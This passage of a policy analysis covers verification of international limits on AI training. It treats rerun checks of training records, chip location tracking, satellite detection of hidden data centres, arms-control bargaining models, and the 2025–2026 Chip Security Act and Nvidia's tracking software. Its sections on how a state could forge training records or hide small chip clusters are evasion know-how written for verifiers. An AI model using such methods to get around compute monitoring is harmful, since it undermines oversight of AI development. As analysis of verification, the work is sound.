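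The odds work much as they did in MIRI's proposal. If a share *p* of the training segments is false and the verifier reruns *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1% of segments false and 300 reruns, *P* is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The number of reruns needed barely depends on the length of the training run. Rerunning 300 segments would repeat 3% of a run with 10,000 segments but only 0.03% of a run with a million, so the method could require relatively little extra computation even for very large projects.

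This again assumes that a rerun exposes every false segment, but a careful cheater would try to forge records that pass. If a rerun exposes a false segment only with probability *q*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how quickly good forgeries weaken the method.

| What the state does | Share of segments that are false | Chance that a rerun exposes a false segment | Chance of detection with 300 reruns |
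|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies records crudely | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| Forges records that usually pass | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| Joins parts of different runs together, leaving three false joints in 10,000 segments | 0.03% | 100% | 9% |
| Forges records that always pass | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In the second case, about 3,000 reruns would restore the 95% chance of detection. They would be a wasteful way to find three bad joints, and no number of reruns would help in the last case.

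Baker and colleagues describe several defences. The verifier could quickly test every segment for joints. It could also require the state to randomise the model's starting values and the order of the training data, so that the state can't pick ones that make a forgery work. Models tend to memorise the data they were trained on most recently, so the verifier can check whether each checkpoint has memorised the right data. But researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and someone may invent a forgery that gets past them. Randomising the order of the data also doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning.

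Honest work can fail the check too. AI chips do not always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation, and results vary even more between different kinds of chip. If an honest segment failed to match 1% of the time, then by the same formula 300 reruns would have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors would need a comparison that almost never fails honest work, or a reliable way to investigate mismatches. Baker and colleagues think developers can control the randomness with little overhead when a finished model answers queries. In some training experiments, random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

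A perfect match would still prove only that the declared work took place, since the same chips might also have done something else. To rule that out, the verifier needs to account for all the computing the chips could have done, which power meters and other sensors can help with. Suppose a state declares that 20,000 chips spent 100 days on a permitted training run that really took 80. The state gains 400,000 chip-days, enough to run 4,000 chips for 100 days on a forbidden project. Inspectors would have to notice that the declared work should have finished sooner, and the state could add pointless calculations to its code to make the longer time look plausible.

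### What engineers would still have to build

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of those answers do not yet exist as working tools. They expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress on several jobs:

- For security features in chips, engineers need open and thoroughly tested designs, a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and software that can recognise disguised models and code. Leading chipmakers would then have to adopt the designs.
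- Network taps need devices that can handle the traffic and software that can tell from it whether a cluster ran only the declared work. The two sides also need small computing clusters that they can guard together.
- Analogue sensors need tamper-proof enclosures and accurate models of how long a declared job should take and how much power it should use. The verifier also needs better tests for forged code and data.

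Close monitoring might also require making and installing millions of devices, one for every AI chip. Using one sensor per server rack would reduce the number but leave a larger margin of error.

Progress has been slow partly because few people have worked on these problems. Security engineers can usually trust somebody, such as the chip's manufacturer or the cloud company, but a verifier dealing with a rival state has to plan for the designer, manufacturer, cloud company and customer all colluding to deceive it. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of verification devices and announced a further $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally, which is tiny compared with the value of the chips the devices would monitor.

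Some pieces already work. Developers have released a limited open-source version of the signed records that link a model to its code and data. The UK government's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. Prototypes that check a chip's location are closer to everyday use, but they do not show what the chip is computing.

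Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the tools first, then having the best available attackers try to break them, and only then mass-producing them. If this takes about five years, as Harack and colleagues estimated, a treaty signed sooner would have to rely on inspectors and whistleblower programmes. Until the tools were ready, its members would have to accept weaker assurance or much more intrusive access.

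### Chips that nobody has declared

All of these workload checks begin with a declared data centre, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat monitoring as one of three jobs. The parties to an agreement must prevent prohibited uses of monitored chips, make sure new chips enter monitored facilities, and find existing chips outside the system.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two manageable because each has a drastic fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can have its power cut. If inspectors cannot track new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about monitoring, mainly because they want the chips to keep doing useful work while inspectors watch.

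Inspectors have no similar fallback for chips whose location is unknown. Epoch AI placed only about 15% of frontier AI chips at known facilities, but it searched only for large, visible sites, so a determined effort would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips it did not trace to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Even when inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is.

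Satellites can find the largest facilities by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site, enough for 10,000 H100s, could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it usually needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. This equipment stands out because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

The evidence on detecting smaller sites is thinner. The satellite classifier behind the 10-megawatt threshold missed four facilities, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses show a weakness, but they are too few to establish where detection becomes impossible. They do have a convincing physical explanation, which is that small data centres use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. Electricity records have a similar limit, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a site with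 100 H100s. There are also far more small sites, with 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts compared with somewhere between 335 and 1,325 known ones above 10 megawatts.

Whether these small sites matter depends on how much computing a violation requires, and proposed agreements differ widely on this. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, another proposal sets the limit at 10<sup>25</sup>, and two others set it at 10<sup>27</sup>. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit, assuming each H100 completes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, or about 40% of its peak rate.

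| Hidden H100s | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Inspectors could safely ignore a cluster of 1,000 chips under a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but under MIRI's limit that cluster could complete a forbidden run in a month. It would be about a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect. MIRI's draft would also require monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100s, which draw only about 16 kilowatts.

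The limit will probably have to fall over time, because more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less computing. Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and developers later learn to get the same result with a hundredth of the computing. The limit must then drop to 10<sup>25</sup>, which 10,000 hidden chips could reach in 29 days, compared with eight years for the old limit. Better chips also pack more computing into a smaller building, and new training methods let developers spread a run across several sites with slow connections between them.

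Detection fails first because it depends on the size of the hidden facility. Inspectors can monitor declared chips and follow new ones from the factory, whether there are 100 or 100,000. A state might eventually build a secret chip factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to remain larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. A hidden data centre becomes harder to find as it shrinks because it looks more ordinary, needs less power and cooling, and has fewer employees who might talk.

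An agreement would help inspectors search, but a government that planned to cheat could sign it and still keep its chips hidden. Governments could allow surveillance flights, share electricity records and let inspectors enter buildings at short notice. The inspectors would still need a reason to choose one building over another. If a hidden site resembled a million ordinary buildings and inspectors visited 1,000 of them at random in a year, they would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

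Whistleblowers and spies can still find sites that satellites miss, and Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers might remain useful even if a state spread its chips across many small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have abilities that do not appear in public research. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which they accept might stop an agreement before the technical limits do.

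### Readiness by question

These grades combine the evidence on each tool with the opponent it would face.

| Question and method | Demonstrated? | Deployable at scale? | Trustworthy against a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are exported chips? Delay-based checks | Yes, on H100s with cooperative operators | Probably within about a year, though reliability at global scale is unknown | No, because a state might extract the chips' keys |
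| Where are declared chips? Physical inspection | Yes | Yes for large data centres, if owners admit inspectors | Largely, with repeat visits, cameras and checks for tampering |
| What are declared chips computing? Technical layers | In part, through limited experiments and pilots | No | No, until engineers solve the remaining problems and attackers test the results |
| What are declared chips computing? Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, in other fields | Yes, with limited preparation | Unclear, because a small and loyal team might keep the secret |
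| Are there undeclared sites with at least 10,000 H100s? | Yes, when nobody tries to hide them | Yes, by satellite | Uncertain, because a state could conceal the site |
| Are there undeclared sites with 1,000 H100s or fewer? | Not reliably | No | No |

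## The case that willingness and technical readiness depend on each other

People who hold the third view think it is a mistake to ask whether political will or technology is the obstacle, because a government's willingness to be inspected depends partly on what the tools would reveal about it. Much of their evidence comes from arms control research.

### A level of monitoring that both sides can accept

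Military spending took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, and rivals could in principle save much of that money by agreeing to limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they rarely do because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which the access that lets one side verify the other's compliance could also help it in a war or an arms race. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by giving enough access.

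Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

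Coe and Vaynman treat monitoring as a single quantity, the probability *t* that the monitoring state detects a violation. A deal requires *t* to be high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the inspected state. Their full model follows two states bargaining over many rounds, but a simpler version shows where the two limits come from.

Let *G* be what a state gains if it cheats undetected, *L* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *t* the probability that it is caught. The state has no expected net gain from cheating if the expected loss, *t* × *L*, is at least as large as the expected gain, (1 − *t*) × *G*. This means *t* must be at least *G* / (*G* + *L*).

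Now let *V* be what the monitoring state gains by keeping the deal. Suppose the secrets it picks up along the way are worth *s* × *t* to it, so that *s* measures how revealing the tool is. If those secrets are worth more than *V*, the monitoring state would rather break the deal and exploit them. This sets the upper limit, and a deal is possible only if some *t* satisfies both:

*G* / (*G* + *L*) ≤ *t* ≤ *V* / *s*

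Suppose *G* is 6, *L* is 4, *V* is 4 and *s* is 8. Detection must be at least 0.6 to deter cheating, but anything above 0.5 is unsafe for the inspected state, so no level of monitoring works. An observer who saw the government refuse inspection might well blame a lack of political will. If engineers then build a tool that detects violations equally well but reveals less, so that *s* falls to 5, the upper limit rises to 0.8. Any level from 0.6 to 0.8 would now support a deal, even though neither government wants one more than before.

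Something similar happened in the negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but the US government later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The Americans then devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

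The upper limit does not matter if other states can see enough from outside, because the inspected state then reveals nothing extra by signing. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the great powers managed to limit battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. Spies could easily spot a battleship under construction. Satellites might similarly support a limit on the number of very large data centres, but not on what the chips inside compute.

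### Why data centres are an awkward case

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies this research to AI. He draws on two technological properties that Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, use to explain why some weapons are harder to control than others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a prohibited use from a permitted one. When it is low, inspectors need closer access to have the same chance of detecting a violation. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, the same access exposes more unrelated secrets. Low distinguishability and high integration would both raise *s* in the worked example.

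Missile silos are easy to monitor because they are conspicuous and have few other uses. But a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, which helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system.

Daley places data centres somewhere between the two. A cluster of thousands of AI chips is a recognisable industrial installation, but it may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the military. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also show how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

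The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on what inspectors want to know. They can count the chips in a commercial data centre without learning much about what they are used for. To check a workload, they need information much closer to the owner's most valuable secrets. A search for undeclared chips could take them into military buildings that have nothing to do with AI.

A state could protect its military computing by moving it into separate buildings and opening only the commercial ones to inspectors. The nuclear deal between Iran and the United States similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases. But the closed buildings would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run, so the arrangement would work only if inspectors could limit how many AI chips went into them.

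### How much detection is enough

The lower limit in the worked example depends partly on judgment, because nobody can measure *G* or *L*. Suppose a monitoring system detects 70% of violations. An official who thinks a rival would gain 6 by cheating and lose 4 if caught needs a detection rate of 60%, so the system is adequate. A colleague who agrees about how well the equipment works but thinks the gain would be 16 needs 80%, and will call the same system inadequate. The Stimson Center, a think tank, similarly traces disagreements over whether a treaty is "verifiable" to assumptions about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the possible responses.

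The political scientist Nancy Gallagher made this argument at length in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), which treats judging a rival's compliance as a political problem in its own right. She found that test-ban negotiators agreed on verification when the key players, at home and abroad, wanted an accord and thought workable verification would impose a tolerable burden. Players who did not want an accord used the real difficulties of designing a verification system to block it.

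Technical evidence still limits what anyone can reasonably claim. If a system detects only 10% of violations, it deters cheating only when the penalty is at least nine times the gain. Politicians choose what to accept within such limits. Daley notes that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete test ban and the United States asked for seven, though neither number came from a technical expert.

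He expects the same dispute over any limit on training runs. Governments would have to decide how large a secret run the system must catch, with what probability and how soon. They would also need a rule for adding up a run that a developer had split among several sites. An opponent of the agreement could demand a stricter answer to any of these questions and present it as an engineering requirement.

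Gallagher disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about how much of this opposition is independent of the tools. Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics causes so much trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe, so that neither side will allow enough monitoring to satisfy the other side's hawks. If they are right, less revealing tools should reduce the hawks' opposition, though Gallagher's view implies that some opponents would find another objection. Gleason (2024) supports her view, concluding from a study of space arms control that verification was often blamed when other political and strategic obstacles had done more to stall negotiations.

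### How secrecy and doubt can feed each other

Daley's own argument is that these problems make each other worse. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors observe it. Such an agreement could go wrong in a cycle:

1. One state fears that the monitoring data will reveal its secrets, so it restricts what it hands over.
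2. With less data, the other state is less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Officials and politicians whose consent the agreement needs use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

AI could speed up the cycle. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run may also be better at extracting secrets from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal a laboratory's development schedule when combined with satellite images, hiring records and power consumption. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored data using the AI systems available a few years later.

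A technical improvement can therefore make a deal impossible. The less revealing tool has *s* at 5 and a workable range from 0.6 to 0.8. If new software detects 25% more violations from the same data but doubles the value of the secrets it extracts, *s* rises to 5 × 2 / 1.25 = 8. The upper limit then falls back to 0.5, below the lower limit of 0.6, so no workable range remains. Better analysis helps only if it improves detection faster than spying.

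Daley's main remedy is "filterability", his term for separating the evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore its secrets. This develops an idea from *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), in which Vaynman asks whether states can demonstrate control over the information any new technology collects, and how the technology affects their ability to monitor from outside and to conceal things.

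Daley admits that filterability is unproven for frontier AI computing. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but not across a whole system facing a hostile state. No such safeguard could control what a rival's intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

His second remedy is to test the doubts. Both sides would agree beforehand which kinds of cheating to consider, then have independent teams replicate the tests and publish the uncertainty in their results. A trusted panel could handle the tests that would show people how to evade verification if they were made public. Any new demand for access would then have to be based on tested evidence.

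Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle without ending it. His account is plausible, but it describes an agreement that nobody has tried to negotiate. The cycle also need not run out of control. If each new demand for access were half the size of the one before, their total would never exceed twice the first demand, and the two sides could still reach an agreement.

### Tools that make governments more willing

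The same dependence gives optimists a reason to build tools before anyone has agreed to use them. Scher and Thiergart write that effective verification "could be a catalyst for international agreements", citing research on nuclear arms control. That research includes Toivanen's *The Frontiers of Technology in Warhead Verification* (2017), which argues that verification technologies can influence negotiations by shaping and constraining negotiators' arguments. A working device makes it harder for a diplomat to dismiss a limit as unverifiable.

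Harack and colleagues argue that, for AI, near-term research and government policy can lower both the cost of later agreements and the security worries about them. One scheme would combine simple verification hardware in each data centre with a jointly verified facility that could check sensitive records without disclosing them. In the worked example, this would lower *s*. They don't expect this approach to work everywhere, since detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political and technical barriers.

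Building tools first could also get around an old argument about whether inspection should come before disarmament. According to a study published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States regarded promises to disarm as empty without assured controls during early disarmament talks, while the Soviet Union regarded inspection before disarmament as espionage. Engineers from both sides can test a device on dummy equipment without settling that dispute.

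The history of the INF Treaty only partly supports the view that better verification tools create political will. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, a case study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that technical preparation mattered, but only after a delay. Engineers had developed the treaty's verification methods before the subject came up in the negotiations, and the methods became useful once political conditions had shifted. This suggests that good tools let governments act quickly once they want an agreement, but may not make them want one.

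Soviet leaders changed their minds partly for reasons unrelated to the new sensor. Coe and Vaynman report that they came to believe their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence, and concluded that inspections might embarrass the military but would have little effect on the balance of power. In the model this counts as a fall in *s*, even though no technical work caused it.

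In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. States that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification, while states that previously relied on informal understandings may sign a deal with only light monitoring. Political will can evidently change before the technology does, but a new government that wants intensive verification still needs tools that work.

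### When one factor still binds

Even if will and readiness affect each other, one of them can be the obstacle in a particular case. The table extends the worked example by adding the best detection rate the tools could achieve with full access. A deal needs a detection rate that deters cheating, is safe for the inspected state and is one the tools can achieve.

| Situation | Rate needed to deter cheating | Highest safe rate | Best rate the tools can reach | What would make a deal possible |
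|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools reveal too much | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Less revealing tools |
| The tools detect too little | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Tools that detect more |
| Cheating would bring a decisive advantage | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Harsher penalties or less revealing tools |
| The monitoring state gains nothing from a deal | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | A reason to want a deal |

Technical work alone can resolve a refusal that looks political only when the tools reveal too much. This may often be the case for workload checks between rivals. Searching for small hidden clusters is closer to the second row, because even inspectors with generous access would not know which buildings to enter.

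The third row, where *G* rises from 6 to 36, matters for AI because a rival might hope to gain a decisive lead. Governments could bring the required rate back to 0.8 by raising the penalty *L* from 4 to 9, or engineers could make the tools slightly less revealing. The obstacle here is both political and technical, so the sensible choice is whichever change is easier.

In the last row, no tool that leaks anything can help. Daley also concedes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". He thinks a country that expected its lead in AI to last would have little reason to accept monitoring that weakened that lead.

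Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful result. In their model, if monitoring reveals only whether each side is complying, the two sides can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. But the model assumes that a state saves money by giving up arms. A company that gives up a large training run may also lose a valuable product, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves out costly restrictions on civilian activity. A tool that reveals only compliance might therefore be less persuasive for AI than for missiles.

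The claim that will and readiness depend on each other also risks fitting any outcome. If a government rejects a tool, someone can say the tool revealed too much. If the government accepts it, they can say the tool created the will. To test the claim, researchers need to know how dangerous the tool looked to the inspected state without inferring it from whether the state accepted the tool.

Coe and Vaynman partly manage this by using internal records. In 1951, for example, the CIA recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show him and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. But Coe and Vaynman already knew the outcomes when they interpreted these records. They also examined only three historical settings, although these account for almost 40%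 of the world's arming over two centuries.

One finding that would count against the claim is a government that kept refusing limits after accepting that monitoring was good enough. The Reagan administration came close when it announced that a complete nuclear test ban was not an American priority, even if the ban could be satisfactorily verified. Daley's proposal for agreed tests would provide better evidence on AI. If opponents of an agreement had to state beforehand how much detection and secrecy would satisfy them, observers could see whether they dropped their objections once a tool met those figures.

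## The attempt to require chip tracking in the United States, 2025–2026

Between May 2025 and December 2026, American lawmakers tried to pass a law requiring companies to track the AI chips they export. Over those 19 months, the politics changed a great deal, but the main tracking technique, delay-based location verification, changed little. If the technology had been the obstacle, political change alone should have achieved little. The episode is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of whether political will or technical readiness holds back verification, though an imperfect one.

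### The bill and Nvidia's response

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would have required chipmakers to include location-verification technology in a chip before exporting it. The sponsors said this technology already existed. Nvidia had not publicly confirmed that, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

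Nvidia based its public argument on security, warning in an August 2025 blog post that backdoors and kill switches in chips "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025), a republished Reuters story, presents the post as an appeal against location verification. The White House had also recommended such verification, so Nvidia was opposing an idea with support in both Congress and the executive branch.

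Nvidia has itself distinguished such software from backdoors, saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors" (quoted by CAIS Action Fund). But the company had some reason to worry about where the bill might lead. An early version, shown in the marked-up text of the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required officials to study ways of altering illegally acquired chips.

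Nvidia reportedly went further in private. Former congressional staffers told the news site Semafor that in 2025 the company said it could not do what the bill required, because tracking would take entirely new technology and would be easy to spoof even then. One staffer recalled a committee spending six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. The staffers are unnamed, and Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays their claims second-hand, so the claims deserve some caution.

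### A chip bill that needed no new technology

In December 2025 Congress left another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Gain AI Act would have let American companies buy AI chips before anyone could sell them to China. Congress has passed the NDAA, a defence bill, every year for half a century, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

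Maggie Eastland reports for Bloomberg that Nvidia led the lobbying campaign against the measure, with White House backing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Republican senators that month. He told reporters that he supported export controls but that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* reports that the company also argued there was no evidence that American buyers had to wait for chips.

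Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* put its possible AI chip sales to China at up to $50 billion over the following year. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* found that Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and that its lobbyists increased from four to 34. The Semiconductor Industry Association spent another $1.8 million in 2025. A former official there told CBS that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had come to dominate the association. If so, the association's objections to chip tracking were not independent of Nvidia's.

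Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the Gain AI Act, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. Nvidia spent about that much on all its federal lobbying that year, so he was probably exaggerating.

A similar dispute followed in January 2026 over the terms for exporting H200 chips to China. Officials wanted sellers to know who their cloud customers were and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. According to Semafor, Teter called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. The Commerce Department said it routinely adjusted licence terms in response to companies' legitimate concerns.

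Neither rule needed a new tool. Sellers could have used ordinary paperwork to offer chips to American buyers first or to ask customers who they were. Nvidia resisted both rules, which suggests it would have opposed some restrictions on its sales however good the technology was. The Gain AI Act is weaker evidence about tracking in particular, because the White House, which helped defeat the act, had recommended location verification.

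### What Nvidia built

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built its delay-based location software, now called Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program sends data from the chips, such as their temperature, power use and faults, to a cloud service run by Nvidia, where the customer can see all its chips on one dashboard.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026 and supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips. It uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware is genuine. It does not do this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, so a false report from those chips may be harder to spot.

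In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged the software unlikely to work as a serious anti-smuggling control because installing it was optional and it could not disable a chip. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling.

By December Nvidia had been demonstrating the feature privately for months, according to Freedom Bunker. One former congressional staffer accused the company of lying to Congress about feasibility while it was building the feature. Another explanation is that Nvidia and Congress meant different things by "feasible". Software can locate the chips of a customer who installs it, but no software can reliably locate the chips of a smuggler who tampers with it. This explanation clears Nvidia only if it told Congress about both cases, and by the staffers' account it said the tracking could not be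 done.

### How the bill changed

While Nvidia was building its software, lawmakers were making the bill easier to comply with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a revised text for the defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The table compares this text with the House draft of July 2025.

| | House draft, July 2025 | Proposed amendment, June 2026 |
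|---|---|---|
| What companies must be able to verify | The chip's location | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
| Accepted mechanisms | Periodic audits, company certifications, pings, or another method that locates chips with significant confidence | Periodic audits, company certifications, pings, or another method that shows with significant confidence that nobody diverted the chip |
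| Deadline for the requirement | One year after enactment, instead of the original 180 days | One year after enactment, with a report to Congress at 210 days and proposed rules at 270 |
| Limit on what Commerce can require | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment | The same, and only as far as Commerce's own report recommends |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Licensed exporters must report credible information | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
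| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | Available if Commerce first extends American controls to foreign-made chips and this proves insufficient, with seven days' notice to Congress | Available if tracking unduly burdens American competitiveness and conflicts with national security, and other export powers have proved insufficient, with 30 days' notice |

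The list of accepted mechanisms matters most for the question of readiness. Pings are one option among several, so Commerce could carry out the law faithfully without them, by relying on audits or on certifications from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. That makes the law easier to implement, but passing it would not prove that Congress had accepted the ping-based tool.

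*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill accepts "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A company that knew the date could remove incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. It could also bring diverted chips back to be counted, though moving thousands of chips across a border and back would be expensive and risky. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticises the bill's long deadlines and suspects that industry pressure extended them.

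The range of tools that officials had to study also narrowed. The early version required them to examine workload verification, but the June amendment mentions only ways of preventing tampering and unauthorised use, plus any other method the Commerce Secretary chooses. The amended Act focused on chips' location and did little to encourage work on verifying what they compute.

Nothing in the bill "may be construed to direct" the Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. This means the bill does not order Commerce to impose these requirements, which is less definite than the ban on kill switches that CAIS Action Fund says it contains. Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so any authority it already had to impose such requirements would remain.

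The feasibility clause could also delay the use of newer techniques. Commerce has up to a year to issue its rule, but the rule can use only techniques that were feasible on the day the Act became law. Techniques that became feasible later would have to wait for the separate process for stronger mechanisms. If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, the first tracking requirement would be due by the end of 2027. Commerce would have to assess stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and then once a year for three more years. It could impose a requirement up to two years after each assessment. The first assessment could therefore lead to a requirement as late as the end of 2030, and the last as late as about the end of 2033, but Commerce might never impose one.

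### The politics shift

According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own. The Senate version included the Chip Security Act, a measure to block exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a measure to press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

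Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress that month, in part by opposing the AI industry. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, the bills also gained momentum from reports of a relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under investigation for suspected chip diversion.

In an interview on 12 November, Foster described Nvidia's private assurance that it could track its chips. He had not asked the company's representatives why it didn't adopt such tools voluntarily. According to Infobae, he expected "a lot of political pressure" on companies to verify locations properly.

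Earlier that month, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Nvidia would require cloud companies in the region to join Fleet Intelligence to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so Nvidia could put pressure on these companies without a law. But the software was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

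On 30 November Nvidia announced a broader requirement. Companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds", would have to use Fleet Intelligence so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

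The announcement left out much of what would make the requirement binding. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chip generations it covered or what would happen to a company that refused. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* likewise found no enforcement procedures or penalties.

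Three days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three chip measures, but the final text was not yet public. By her account, the Act would have Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. When she reported this on 4 December, the Act was likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

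### What the industry stood to lose

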